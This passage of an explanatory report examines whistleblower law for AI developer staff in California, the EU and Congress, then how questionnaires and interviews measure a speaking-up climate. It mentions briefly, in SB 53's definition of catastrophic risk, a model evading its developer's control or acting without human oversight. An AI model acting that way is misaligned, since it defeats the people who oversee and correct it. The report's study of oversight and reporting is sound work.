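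A covered employee can report two kinds of matter. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The statute defines such a risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must do one of the following:

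- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The researcher with the odd transcripts might qualify under the third item. An employee worried that a chatbot worsens its users' mental illnesses probably would not, even if hundreds of people were harmed, because the harm would come from many separate incidents.

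The other reportable matter is a violation of SB 53's own safety rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it does not, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that ignores its published framework therefore now breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff who are not covered employees, including the salesperson.

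Under SB 53, a frontier developer also may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer lawfully block such a report. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who goes to them must rely on other protections.

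Large developers must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger or violation exists. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done, which is more than OpenAI's policy promises for AI safety concerns. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. The statute does not specify who should investigate an accused chief executive. The $1 million penalty does not cover these duties either, so an employee would probably have to sue to enforce them.

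| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's whistleblower provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Violations of any law or regulation | Catastrophic dangers, even lawful ones, and violations of SB 53 |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
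| Trade secrets | No protection for breaching their confidentiality | No equivalent exclusion |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of large developers |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same |

Trade secret law could matter to a tester who wants to attach logs to a report. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" to the Attorney General and has no exception for trade secrets. But other trade secret laws still apply, so a careful employee would ask a lawyer before attaching them.

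Frontier developers must either display a notice of these rights at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send it to every covered employee each year and have them acknowledge it. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the notices and the secure channel but judged the protections inadequate overall. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about reports from covered employees.

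### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Most smaller companies do not need a channel, but they still may not retaliate. The Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Its burden of proof also favours workers more than California's does. Once workers show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

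The Directive applies only to breaches of certain areas of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. Breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, were added late. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports of these breaches did not automatically qualify for protection until 2 August 2026, though some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already did.

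White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect shortly before that date, on 27 July 2026, and postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, with the first now due in December 2027. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities still began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower protection has therefore probably applied since then.

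Staff can report directly to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Its online form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models. Users can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the form too, but the protection against retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries, and a Californian court would be unlikely to apply those to that engineer's job.

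### Risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary code that addresses the speaking-up climate itself, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers only the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

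Under Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven example indicators, the fourth being that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks". The same surveys should find that staff know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Other indicators are that staff actively use internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports, that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and that decisions about risk are open to challenge.

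Under the measure, staff surveys are an officially recognised way to assess a company's climate for speaking up, but signatories don't have to run them. The indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on indicators other than surveys. The measure sets no survey questions, minimum response rate or passing score, and a company that got a bad result would not have to publish it. Signatories must keep records of their risk-management measures to show the AI Office on request, which may allow the Office to ask for survey results.

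The last indicator is a promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. The promise could cover the researcher's odd transcripts, because the information doesn't have to show a breach of law. But the code is voluntary, so the promise gives an employee weaker support in court than a statute would. The drafters named whistleblower protection as a remaining gap in EU law. They asked for a dedicated AI Office channel with the same rights as national ones, including response deadlines, options for going public and clarity about trade secrets. The online form meets part of that request.

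### Congress and the state laws

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that in late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

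The bill would protect more people than SB 53 does, because it covers current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. It also covers more subjects, including security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. An employee could therefore report a dangerous but lawful release without having to predict 50 casualties. Reports could go to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

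Other proposals in Congress could remove state protections. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. In September Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

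The draft would leave general state laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights in place, and section 1102.5, as a general employment law, would probably survive too. But staff can use it to report a broken safety framework only because SB 53 makes breaking the framework illegal. If Congress cancelled that rule without replacing it, staff would lose this use of section 1102.5, because they would again be reporting lawful conduct. If Congress replaced the rule with a federal duty to follow a safety plan, section 1102.5 would still protect reports of breaches, because it covers federal law as well. SB 53's protection for reports of dangers that break no law would be harder to replace, and the Senate bill is the closest substitute.

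President Trump has also tried to restrain the states, through an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot block states. The November 2026 elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican is president.

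### One report at four employers

Suppose the engineer with the shortened test emails the head of testing and attaches the logs. Three weeks later the company dismisses the engineer for missing two deadlines. The table compares four invented employers. The large developer has $3 billion in revenue, and each laboratory has 40 staff and $20 million.

| Employer | Was cutting the test short illegal? | Must it offer an anonymous channel? | Is the email likely to be protected? |
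|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer in San Francisco | Probably, if the ten days were in its published framework | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory in San Francisco, model of 4 × 10^25 operations | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Laboratory in San Francisco, model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Probably not, but a false public statement about catastrophic risk would be | No | Only if it reveals a catastrophic danger or such a statement |
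| Laboratory in Paris, model of 4 × 10^25 operations | Possibly, under the AI Act | No, as it has fewer than 50 workers | Yes, if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach of the Act |

Even at the large developer, the engineer has to choose the right argument. The test was meant to show whether the model could help a person break into computer systems, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the danger alone may not qualify. The better argument is that the company broke its published promise to test for ten days. The company might reply that a test of help for human hackers lies outside the framework the law requires. The engineer needs only to have had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, even if the company is right on that point.

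The next issue is why the company dismissed the engineer. A message in which the head of testing complained that the engineer "won't drop the four days" would be strong evidence that the email contributed. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for the missed deadlines. It would struggle to show this if three colleagues had missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs. It would have a strong defence if it had drafted the dismissal letter before the email arrived.

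At the San Francisco laboratory with the smaller model, the engineer's case would probably fail before anyone considered the motive for the dismissal. The model used 40% of the computing power needed for SB 53 to apply, so the statute does not oblige the laboratory to follow its own safety policy. The engineer could have the same logs, hostile message and dismissal and still have no claim under either California statute. That might change if the laboratory had sent its false safety report to customers or investors, because the engineer could then reasonably suspect fraud.

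### Leaks and reports made in bad faith

Critics argue that wide protection would encourage staff to leak trade secrets, as AI executives fear. It may also attract people with bad motives. An employee who expects to be dismissed could file a safety report first, knowing that any dismissal would then look like retaliation. Under California's burden of proof, the employer would need unusually strong evidence to dismiss someone who was bad at the job.

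Concern about leaks is a weak argument against laws like SB 53, because they protect reports to superiors and public authorities but not to newspapers or competitors. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. The argument is stronger against the EU's Directive, which sometimes protects public disclosure.

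Bad-faith reports are a more serious problem. The statutes require reasonable cause, or at least good faith for SB 53's internal channel, so they do not protect someone who invents a danger. The Directive also requires EU countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. But someone can report a real problem for selfish reasons. California's statutes do not require pure motives, and they probably should not, because a shortened safety test is just as dangerous when the person reporting it is trying to save their job. A company can protect itself by recording poor performance promptly and treating similar cases alike. This is a greater burden than dismissing people at will, and some employers will keep a weak employee rather than risk a lawsuit. That burden seems modest compared with the harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent, though there is little evidence yet of how often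 staff at AI developers would abuse the protection.

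## Measuring the climate with questionnaires

The law helps the engineer with the shortened test mainly after something has gone wrong. A questionnaire can reveal earlier whether staff expect that raising a concern will get them into trouble or make no difference. Measure 8.3 of the EU's code suggests anonymous staff surveys but leaves the choice of questions to the company.

### How a scale works

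A scale is a set of questionnaire items whose answers researchers combine into one score. A single item is unreliable because people can misread it or answer it on a bad day. Combining several items on the same subject partly cancels out these errors. Researchers usually collect more items than they need and ask experts and future respondents which ones are irrelevant or confusing. They then test the remaining items on a larger sample.

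Respondents typically rate how far they agree with each statement, for example from 1 to 7. Some statements are negative, so agreeing with them points to a bad climate. Researchers reverse the answers to these statements before averaging. On a seven-point scale, they subtract the answer from 8, which turns a 6 into a 2. Mixing positive and negative statements also helps researchers spot people who give every statement the same rating.

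### The main questionnaires

Edmondson's 1999 scale of psychological safety has seven items, which Sesari and colleagues list in full. Three are worded negatively: the team holds mistakes against people, it sometimes rejects people for being different, and it is difficult to ask colleagues for help. The other four cover bringing up problems, taking risks, not having one's efforts undermined, and having one's skills valued. Only one item directly concerns raising a problem, and none mentions anyone above the team.

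The two Speaking Up Climate scales are narrower. One covers safety concerns and the other unprofessional behaviour, meaning negligent or deliberate departures from proper standards of care. Each has five items on speaking up: whether colleagues encourage it, whether it is difficult, whether it leads to meaningful change, whether the culture supports it, and whether respondents see others doing it. *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* (Alshamrani, Basalamah and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers originally validated the scales with trainee doctors at six US academic medical centres, where the answers supported treating the two subjects separately.

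Alshamrani and colleagues gave the scales to 81 radiology trainees at two Saudi hospitals. About 60% agreed that the culture supported raising safety concerns, but only 47% agreed that it supported raising concerns about unprofessional behaviour. The engineer's case contains both kinds of concern. Asking whether four days of testing were enough raises a safety concern, while pointing out that a manager described an unfinished test as complete accuses the manager of unprofessional behaviour. A company that surveyed staff only about safety concerns could miss the kind that is harder to raise.

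The Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire, or SUPS-Q, comes from Switzerland and measures both climate and behaviour. Its climate half has 11 items in three groups:

- Psychological safety (five items) covers whether respondents can rely on colleagues and supervisors, and whether these people react appropriately to concerns.
- Encouragement (three items) covers whether respondents see others speak up, and whether colleagues and supervisors encourage them to do so.
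- Resignation (three items) covers difficulty in raising concerns, frustration at repeating the same rules, and discouragement because nothing changes.

In the other half, respondents report how often in the past four weeks they had concerns, voiced them and withheld them, on a scale from "never" to "more than ten times". The questionnaire also lists six possible barriers to speaking up, and respondents rate how likely they would be to speak up in a hypothetical situation.

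Combining the three climate scores into one can hide important differences between them. Suppose the engineer averages 5.6 out of 7 for psychological safety, 3.7 for encouragement and 5.0 for resignation. Reversing the resignation answers turns 5.0 into 3.0, and the average across all 11 items is then 4.4, near the middle of the scale. The separate scores show that the engineer feels fairly safe but expects nothing to change.

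Questionnaires also need to measure how many concerns staff have, because people with more concerns can both voice more and withhold more. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) surveyed 471 staff at five Swiss clinics. Those who often cared for acutely ill patients had more concerns than their colleagues, and they both spoke up more and withheld more. Either of the last two figures alone would have given a misleading picture of their willingness to speak up. Safety testers at an AI developer probably also have more concerns than their colleagues, and so voice and withhold more of them.

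In the four weeks before the survey, 83% of respondents had raised a concern at least once and 41% had withheld one. The figures total 124%, so about 24% of respondents or more must have done both.

### Reliability

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale. It is high when those who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, after reversing the negative ones. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. If the items vary about equally, alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

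alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Three items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. Eleven items with the same average correlation give 4.4 ÷ 5, or 0.88. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related, and a short scale with items that are just as good can fall below 0.7.

*Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire* (Ahn and Kim, 2024) tested the SUPS-Q with 314 nurses recruited online through blogs, nursing organisations and social media. Alpha was 0.88 for both psychological safety and encouragement, but 0.67 for resignation. The table compares this study with others that used the questionnaire, including *What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers* (Kim, Nishino and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 474 staff of a Malaysian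 hospital.

| Alpha for each part | Swiss hospitals (original) | Swiss rehabilitation clinics | Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Encouragement | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Resignation | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Concerns held | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Concerns withheld | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Concerns voiced | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

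No column is best throughout. Reliability depends on who answers as well as on the items, so an AI developer could not assume that the Swiss or Korean figures apply to its own staff.

The low Korean figure for resignation has at least two possible explanations. First, alpha can come out too low when the items don't all reflect the underlying attitude equally well. McDonald's omega, which doesn't assume that they do, gave 0.77, a value Ahn and Kim consider acceptable. Second, the three items may measure different things. Difficulty raising a concern could reflect fear, while discouragement that nothing changes reflects futility. Staff in the Swiss rehabilitation clinics averaged only 2.5 out of 7 for difficulty, but 3.6 for discouragement and 4.2 for frustration. Anyone who wants to separate fear from futility should therefore look at these items individually.

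A high alpha does not show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Seven items about liking one's colleagues would probably be very consistent with one another, but they would reveal little about what happens to someone who questions a release.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis identifies which answers rise and fall together. If people who trust their colleagues' reactions also trust their supervisors' reactions, the two items may reflect one underlying attitude, or factor. If answers about discouragement vary more independently, that item probably belongs to another factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to its factor.

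Researchers can derive the groups from the data or test groups they have chosen in advance. The SUPS-Q's developers derived theirs from the data with a related method, principal component analysis, and found three components that accounted for 60% of the variation in the climate answers. Ahn and Kim then tested the same three groups in Korea with confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the correlations in the data with those the proposed grouping would produce. The match was good. One common index of fit was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the average discrepancy was 0.05, below the usual limit of 0.08. The loadings ranged from 0.63 to 0.90.

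Researchers use different standards to judge fit. In the Swiss rehabilitation clinics, two indices were good, but Niederhauser and Schwappach called a third, an RMSEA of 0.079, unsatisfactory because they wanted 0.06 or less. Sexton (2025), in *Psychological Safety Culture Survey*, describes a six-item American scale with an RMSEA of 0.08 and calls its fit good. The reported numbers are therefore a better guide than the word "validated".

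A good fit also doesn't establish what the factors mean. Sexton's scale includes an item on whether management would act on the respondent's suggestions. In the SUPS-Q, a similar matter counts towards resignation, so the "psychological safety" scores from the two questionnaires may not be comparable.

Researchers therefore check whether a scale correlates with the measures it should correlate with. Ahn and Kim found that the total climate score had a correlation of 0.68 with both teamwork climate and safety climate on an established questionnaire. The climate scores were also more closely related to silence than to speaking up. Encouragement had a correlation of −0.39 with withholding concerns but only 0.12 with voicing them, and resignation was not significantly related to voicing them. Earlier research on employee voice had similar results. These correlations support the scale, but the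 same nurses answered every question in one sitting, and a nurse in a low mood may have answered all of them more negatively.

### When individual answers add up to a climate

A group shares a speaking-up climate, but its members answer questionnaires individually. The 314 Korean nurses came from many workplaces, so their answers could show whether the questionnaire items belonged together but not whether colleagues agreed. Before averaging a team's answers into a climate score, researchers check how much its members agree and whether teams differ.

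The within-group agreement index compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

Variance measures how far answers lie from their average. If people chose at random among *A* options, the variance would be (*A*² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 4 for a seven-point item and 2 for a five-point one. An agreement index of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers were as scattered as random ones. Researchers often ask for at least 0.7, although this is only a convention.

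Suppose three invented teams of five rate the statement "It is easy to raise a concern about a model here" from 1 to 7.

| Team | Answers | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Security | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Training | 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

The averages for evaluation and security describe their teams well, but the training team's average of 4 describes only one of its five members. Two of the others find it easy to raise concerns and two find it hard, perhaps because they have different managers or because two of them saw what happened to a colleague. Reporting the team as "neutral" would hide this split, which the company needs to know about.

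The intraclass correlation ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual answers is due to the team a person belongs to:

ICC(1) = (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*n* − 1) × *W*)

*W* is the average variance within the teams, here (0.5 + 0.5 + 4.0) ÷ 3, or 1.67. *B* is the variance of the team averages multiplied by the team size, *n*. The averages 6, 5 and 4 have a variance of 1, so *B* is 5. ICC(1) is therefore 3.33 ÷ 11.67, or about 0.29, which means that roughly 29% of the variation is between teams and the rest is within them.

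Agreement can be high even when ICC(1) is low. If all three teams had answered 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, each would have an agreement of 0.875, but ICC(1) would be negative, which researchers treat as zero. The staff would share one climate across the whole company rather than having a separate one in each team.

The agreement index can also overstate a team's agreement, because real people seldom answer at random across the whole scale. If employees who hadn't thought about the question tended to choose between 4 and 7 out of politeness, there would effectively be four options, with a variance of 1.25. The evaluation team's agreement would then fall from 0.875 to 0.6. A careful analyst tries more than one assumption about what uninformative answers look like.

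Sexton's figures suggest that it is worth looking at teams. The share of staff reporting good psychological safety had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 12.2 percentage points across hospitals and other facilities. Across individual work settings it was 22.0 points, with some settings scoring 0% and others 100%. Part of the wider spread among work settings is due to chance. If every setting had ten respondents and a true figure of 50%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points.

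### What the measures capture

Lainidi and colleagues found 45 different measures of voice and silence in their 76 healthcare studies. Thirty dealt specifically with patient safety. Of those 30, only three were purely about silence and 23 were about speaking up, while the other four combined several aspects. Of the 23 measures of speaking up, ten recorded how staff thought their team or organisation regarded it, six recorded what people said they would do, and seven relied on observers who watched staff in simulations. The reviewers' independent raters judged the quality of eight studies to be good, 36 fair and 32 poor, mostly because the studies collected data at only one point in time, gave no reason for their sample size or ignored other possible causes.

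In some of the intention measures, respondents read about a nurse who sees a friend give the wrong dose of a drug to the wrong patient on a night shift, then say how likely they would be to press for a report. In the simulations, observers might grade a participant from 1 for silence to 5 for repeatedly challenging the decision. A hospital could do well on one measure and badly on the other even if both were carried out correctly.

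Stated intentions to speak up are easy to collect, but they may not match behaviour, because people tend to think well of their future selves. In Ahn and Kim's study, nurses read about a senior doctor who examines a wound without gloves or clean hands. How likely they thought they were to intervene correlated only weakly (0.21) with how often they reported speaking up at work, accounting for about 4% of the variation. In the Swiss rehabilitation clinics, staff with management duties expected to speak up more than others in such a situation, but did not report having done so more often. An AI company that asks staff whether they would report a dangerous result should not present the answers as evidence that they do.

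*Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 15 of which used Edmondson's scale. Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, so the scale seems to give consistent answers in research on software teams. Three studies had reworded it, for example to focus on openness to technical suggestions instead of personal vulnerability. Alpha remained high, but the revised items may not have measured the same thing, since a team can welcome suggestions about code and still punish someone who admits to breaking it.

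Each of the 28 studies took all its measurements from the same group of people. If the same developers rate both their team's safety and its performance, a general liking for the team could raise both ratings. Santana and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate the link between safety and performance.

Digital records of behaviour offer a possible check on questionnaires, although the results so far are discouraging. Sesari and colleagues built an index of psychological safety from 60,685 proposed code changes in 26 open-source projects, using nine signs such as the number of comments and whether contributors and reviewers replied to each other. The index had no significant relationship with how safe contributors said the projects felt. The comparison covered only 14 projects, some with a single respondent, so it can't rule out a link. But an AI developer should hesitate to judge its climate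 by the volume of Slack messages, because a long discussion may be a sign of trust or of a bitter argument.

### Why a good score can be wrong

Fear of being identified distorts a survey most where the climate is worst. Someone who expects punishment for raising a concern may also expect it for a critical answer, so the most frightened team could give its climate a good score. Staff can have this fear even if nobody misuses the data, because the survey link looks personal or the questions ask for a job title, a location and a start date. At an AI developer that has searched staff messages for the source of a leak, staff may not trust a promise of anonymity.

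Keeping the raw answers from the employer helps. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, in surveys run by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, every answer goes straight to an outside party, typically a university, and neither Eurocontrol nor the employer sees individual answers.

Loyalty can raise scores even if nobody is afraid. Staff who believe in their laboratory's mission may not want to give its critics a bad result, and those with equity could lose money if a damaging result leaks. People may also describe the company as they wish it were. Specific questions about recent events are less prone to these biases than general ones about culture, because it is easier to agree that "we value openness" than to falsely claim to have voiced a concern last month.

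A survey of current employees leaves out everyone who has left, so the average score can rise simply because unhappy staff resign. Suppose 15 people on a team of 20 rate the climate 5 out of 7 and the other five rate it 2, for an average of 4.25. If those five resign, the next survey gives an average of 5.0, although nobody has changed their mind and the company has lost the people most likely to object. Comparing the same people's answers over time would reveal this, but it requires linking their responses, which makes anonymity harder to promise. The company can also send the questionnaire to former staff.

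People who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who do not. Sesari and colleagues invited about 5,300 contributors and received 59 replies. They discarded two of these, one because it was a protest against the survey and the other because it stated that an AI agent had completed it. Surveys at AI developers may well receive more replies completed by agents, since staff there delegate much of their routine work to them.

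### A survey for aviation safety specialists

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers an unusually well-documented example of a questionnaire developed for technical specialists. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* quotes an FAA safety engineer, a key whistleblower over Boeing's 737 Max 8, who said that junior staff could give opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". Congress, troubled by such reports, required the agency to survey its aviation safety staff every year. In response to an earlier survey, the FAA had already acknowledged, in a statement quoted by FlightGlobal, that it had problems in its safety culture to address.

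In *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey for High-Performing Aviation Organizations*, FAA researchers Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024) started by gathering more than 700 items from existing questionnaires, including some from nuclear power, spaceflight and air traffic control. They used a model from the International Atomic Energy Agency that divides safety culture into ten traits, one of which is an environment for raising concerns.

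Four researchers sorted the items by trait and dropped those that fitted poorly, which left about 300. Independent experts with doctorates in psychology or human factors then rated from 0 to 100 how well each item measured its subject, and the researchers removed any that averaged below 70, leaving 146. Finally, representatives from across the agency judged whether colleagues in their own units could understand and answer each item. Items needed at least 7 out of 10 to stay on the list, which left 75.

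Asking the staff's own representatives was sensible, because experts can recognise a theoretically sound question but cannot tell whether an aircraft inspector will know the answer. Several of the surviving items would suit an AI developer almost unchanged. One is about whether people feel free to stop work when they are uncertain, and another, from the US nuclear regulator, is about whether leaders explain decisions that go against professional recommendations. The engineer with the shortened test would have a clear answer to both.

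The FAA invited 7,734 employees in one large division to take a survey and kept answers from 2,879 of them, or 37.2%. To keep the survey short, each person saw 20 of the 75 items, two chosen at random for each trait, and the median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes. An outside contractor handled the answers and released results only for groups of at least eight.

Keeping the questionnaire short meant that nobody answered all the items, so the researchers could not use factor analysis to check whether the ten traits were distinct, or find items that added nothing. They strongly recommended giving everyone the full set next time. The FAA survey is a good model for choosing items, but its statistical validation is unfinished.

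Answers about some traits, such as how well the organisation identifies and resolves problems, were hard to interpret because more than 20% were neutral, more than 10% were "not applicable" or "don't know", or both. Worthington and colleagues suggest that the items may not have applied to these respondents or that they were reluctant to answer truthfully, and recommend interviews to find out.

Staff also rated the survey itself. They gave it an average of 4.33 out of 5 for ease of use, but only 2.67 for the statement that managers would make meaningful improvements based on the results. Staff seem to feel that responding is futile, which could discourage them from answering honestly next time. However, the gap between the two scores may be exaggerated. The published figures vary more than a scale from 1 to 5 allows, so the analysts may have counted "don't know" as zero.

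The FAA invited only people who had worked in the division for at least a year, and just over half of the respondents had ten or more years of service. The one-year rule would work badly at a young AI company, and at one growing as fast as Anthropic it could exclude a large part of the workforce. New staff know less about how the company handles concerns, but their expectations still affect whether they speak up.

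### Rewording items for model developers

Some items need new wording before model developers can answer them sensibly. The examples below adapt one item from Edmondson's scale and two from the SUPS-Q. Nobody has tested these versions.

| Original subject | Possible wording | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to take a risk on the team | "On this team, I can question a test result without damaging my standing." | The original covers any interpersonal risk. The new item covers one kind, but nobody will take "risk" to mean releasing a dangerous model. |
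| Supervisors react appropriately to patient safety concerns | "The people who decide on releases react appropriately when I raise concerns about a model." | The people deciding may be several levels up, so more staff may guess or rely on rumours. |
| How often, in four weeks, the respondent kept quiet about information that might have prevented an incident | "In the three months before our last major release, how often did you keep quiet about a result that might have delayed it?" | The longer period covers a whole release but strains memory. Delaying a release is also not the same as preventing harm. |

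Worthington and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can affect answers unpredictably. After changes this large, a company could not compare its scores with published hospital averages and would have to repeat most of the checks.

The first check is whether people understand the items as intended. Ahn and Kim had five nurses test the clarity of their translation, asked six experts to rate each item's relevance, and then interviewed seven more nurses about anything they did not understand. They kept every original item but added examples, defined "error" as a near miss, and explained "shift supervisor" with job titles that Korean hospitals use. A questionnaire for staff at AI developers would similarly need to explain "safety concern", which one person may take to mean a chatbot giving bad medical advice and another a model escaping human control.

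Invented scenes also need to be tested for realism. Niederhauser and Schwappach convened 14 health professionals to adapt the SUPS-Q, but the group could not agree on whether its standard scene was realistic for rehabilitation. The researchers therefore randomly gave each respondent one of two versions. Nurses rated the original scene 4.4 out of 7 for realism, while doctors rated it 2.3. If half the respondents think a scene would never happen, their predictions about how they would act in it are of little use. A scene about a shortened safety test might likewise seem familiar to an evaluation engineer and far-fetched to a chip designer.

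The company would then have to recalculate alpha or omega, repeat the factor analysis, and check agreement within teams. It should also check that the new scores are related to something outside the questionnaire, such as whether staff later use the internal channel. To measure the effect of the wording, it could randomly assign half the staff to the old version of an item and half to the new one. Giving each version to a different department would not isolate that effect, because the departments may have different climates.

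In testing their questionnaire, Ahn and Kim followed guidelines that call for five to 20 respondents per item and at least 200 in total. Some AI developers employ fewer than 200 people. Several companies could test the same wording together if an outside body held the answers and no employer could see another's results.

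## Interviews, case records and reporting figures

A questionnaire can show that a fifth of a team withheld a concern last month, but not what the concerns were or what happened before each person stayed silent. An interviewer can ask about both. The engineer with the shortened test could describe the question in the weekly meeting, the lead's answer, the message that the head of testing ignored, and the memory of the colleague who moved teams. The order of events suggests what to change. If the engineer gave up after the message was ignored, requiring managers to reply would help more than a new hotline.

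Interviews can also explain puzzling survey results, such as the many neutral answers in the FAA's safety survey. But an interviewer knows who is speaking, so frightened staff may be more guarded than they would be on an anonymous form. People also remember events as more orderly than they were, especially if they have described them before.

### Running an interview programme

The interviewer should have no say over anyone's pay and nothing to gain from a favorable result. An outside firm is usually better than the company's HR department, although a firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to report favorable findings.

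If a company asks for volunteers to be interviewed, it will hear mostly from people with a grievance or a strong loyalty. Drawing interviewees at random from every team avoids this. The company should also approach everyone who has made a report, because choosing among them could let it leave out those it treated worst. Brown and Roberts (2005), in *Whistling while they work*, planned interviews with everyone who had reported wrongdoing in selected Australian agencies, and with the staff who handled their cases and the managers concerned.

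Interviewers can protect participants by keeping interview notes outside the company and reporting only points that several people made. Removing names is not enough, because a remark about system logs, for example, could still identify the engineer who made it.

Interviewers should ask everyone the same core questions and follow up where an answer is unclear. "Tell me about the last time you had a doubt about a model" is a better opening than "Do you feel safe speaking up?" because it leads people to describe an event, which the interviewer can then go through step by step. People who had a doubt but stayed silent can also answer it.

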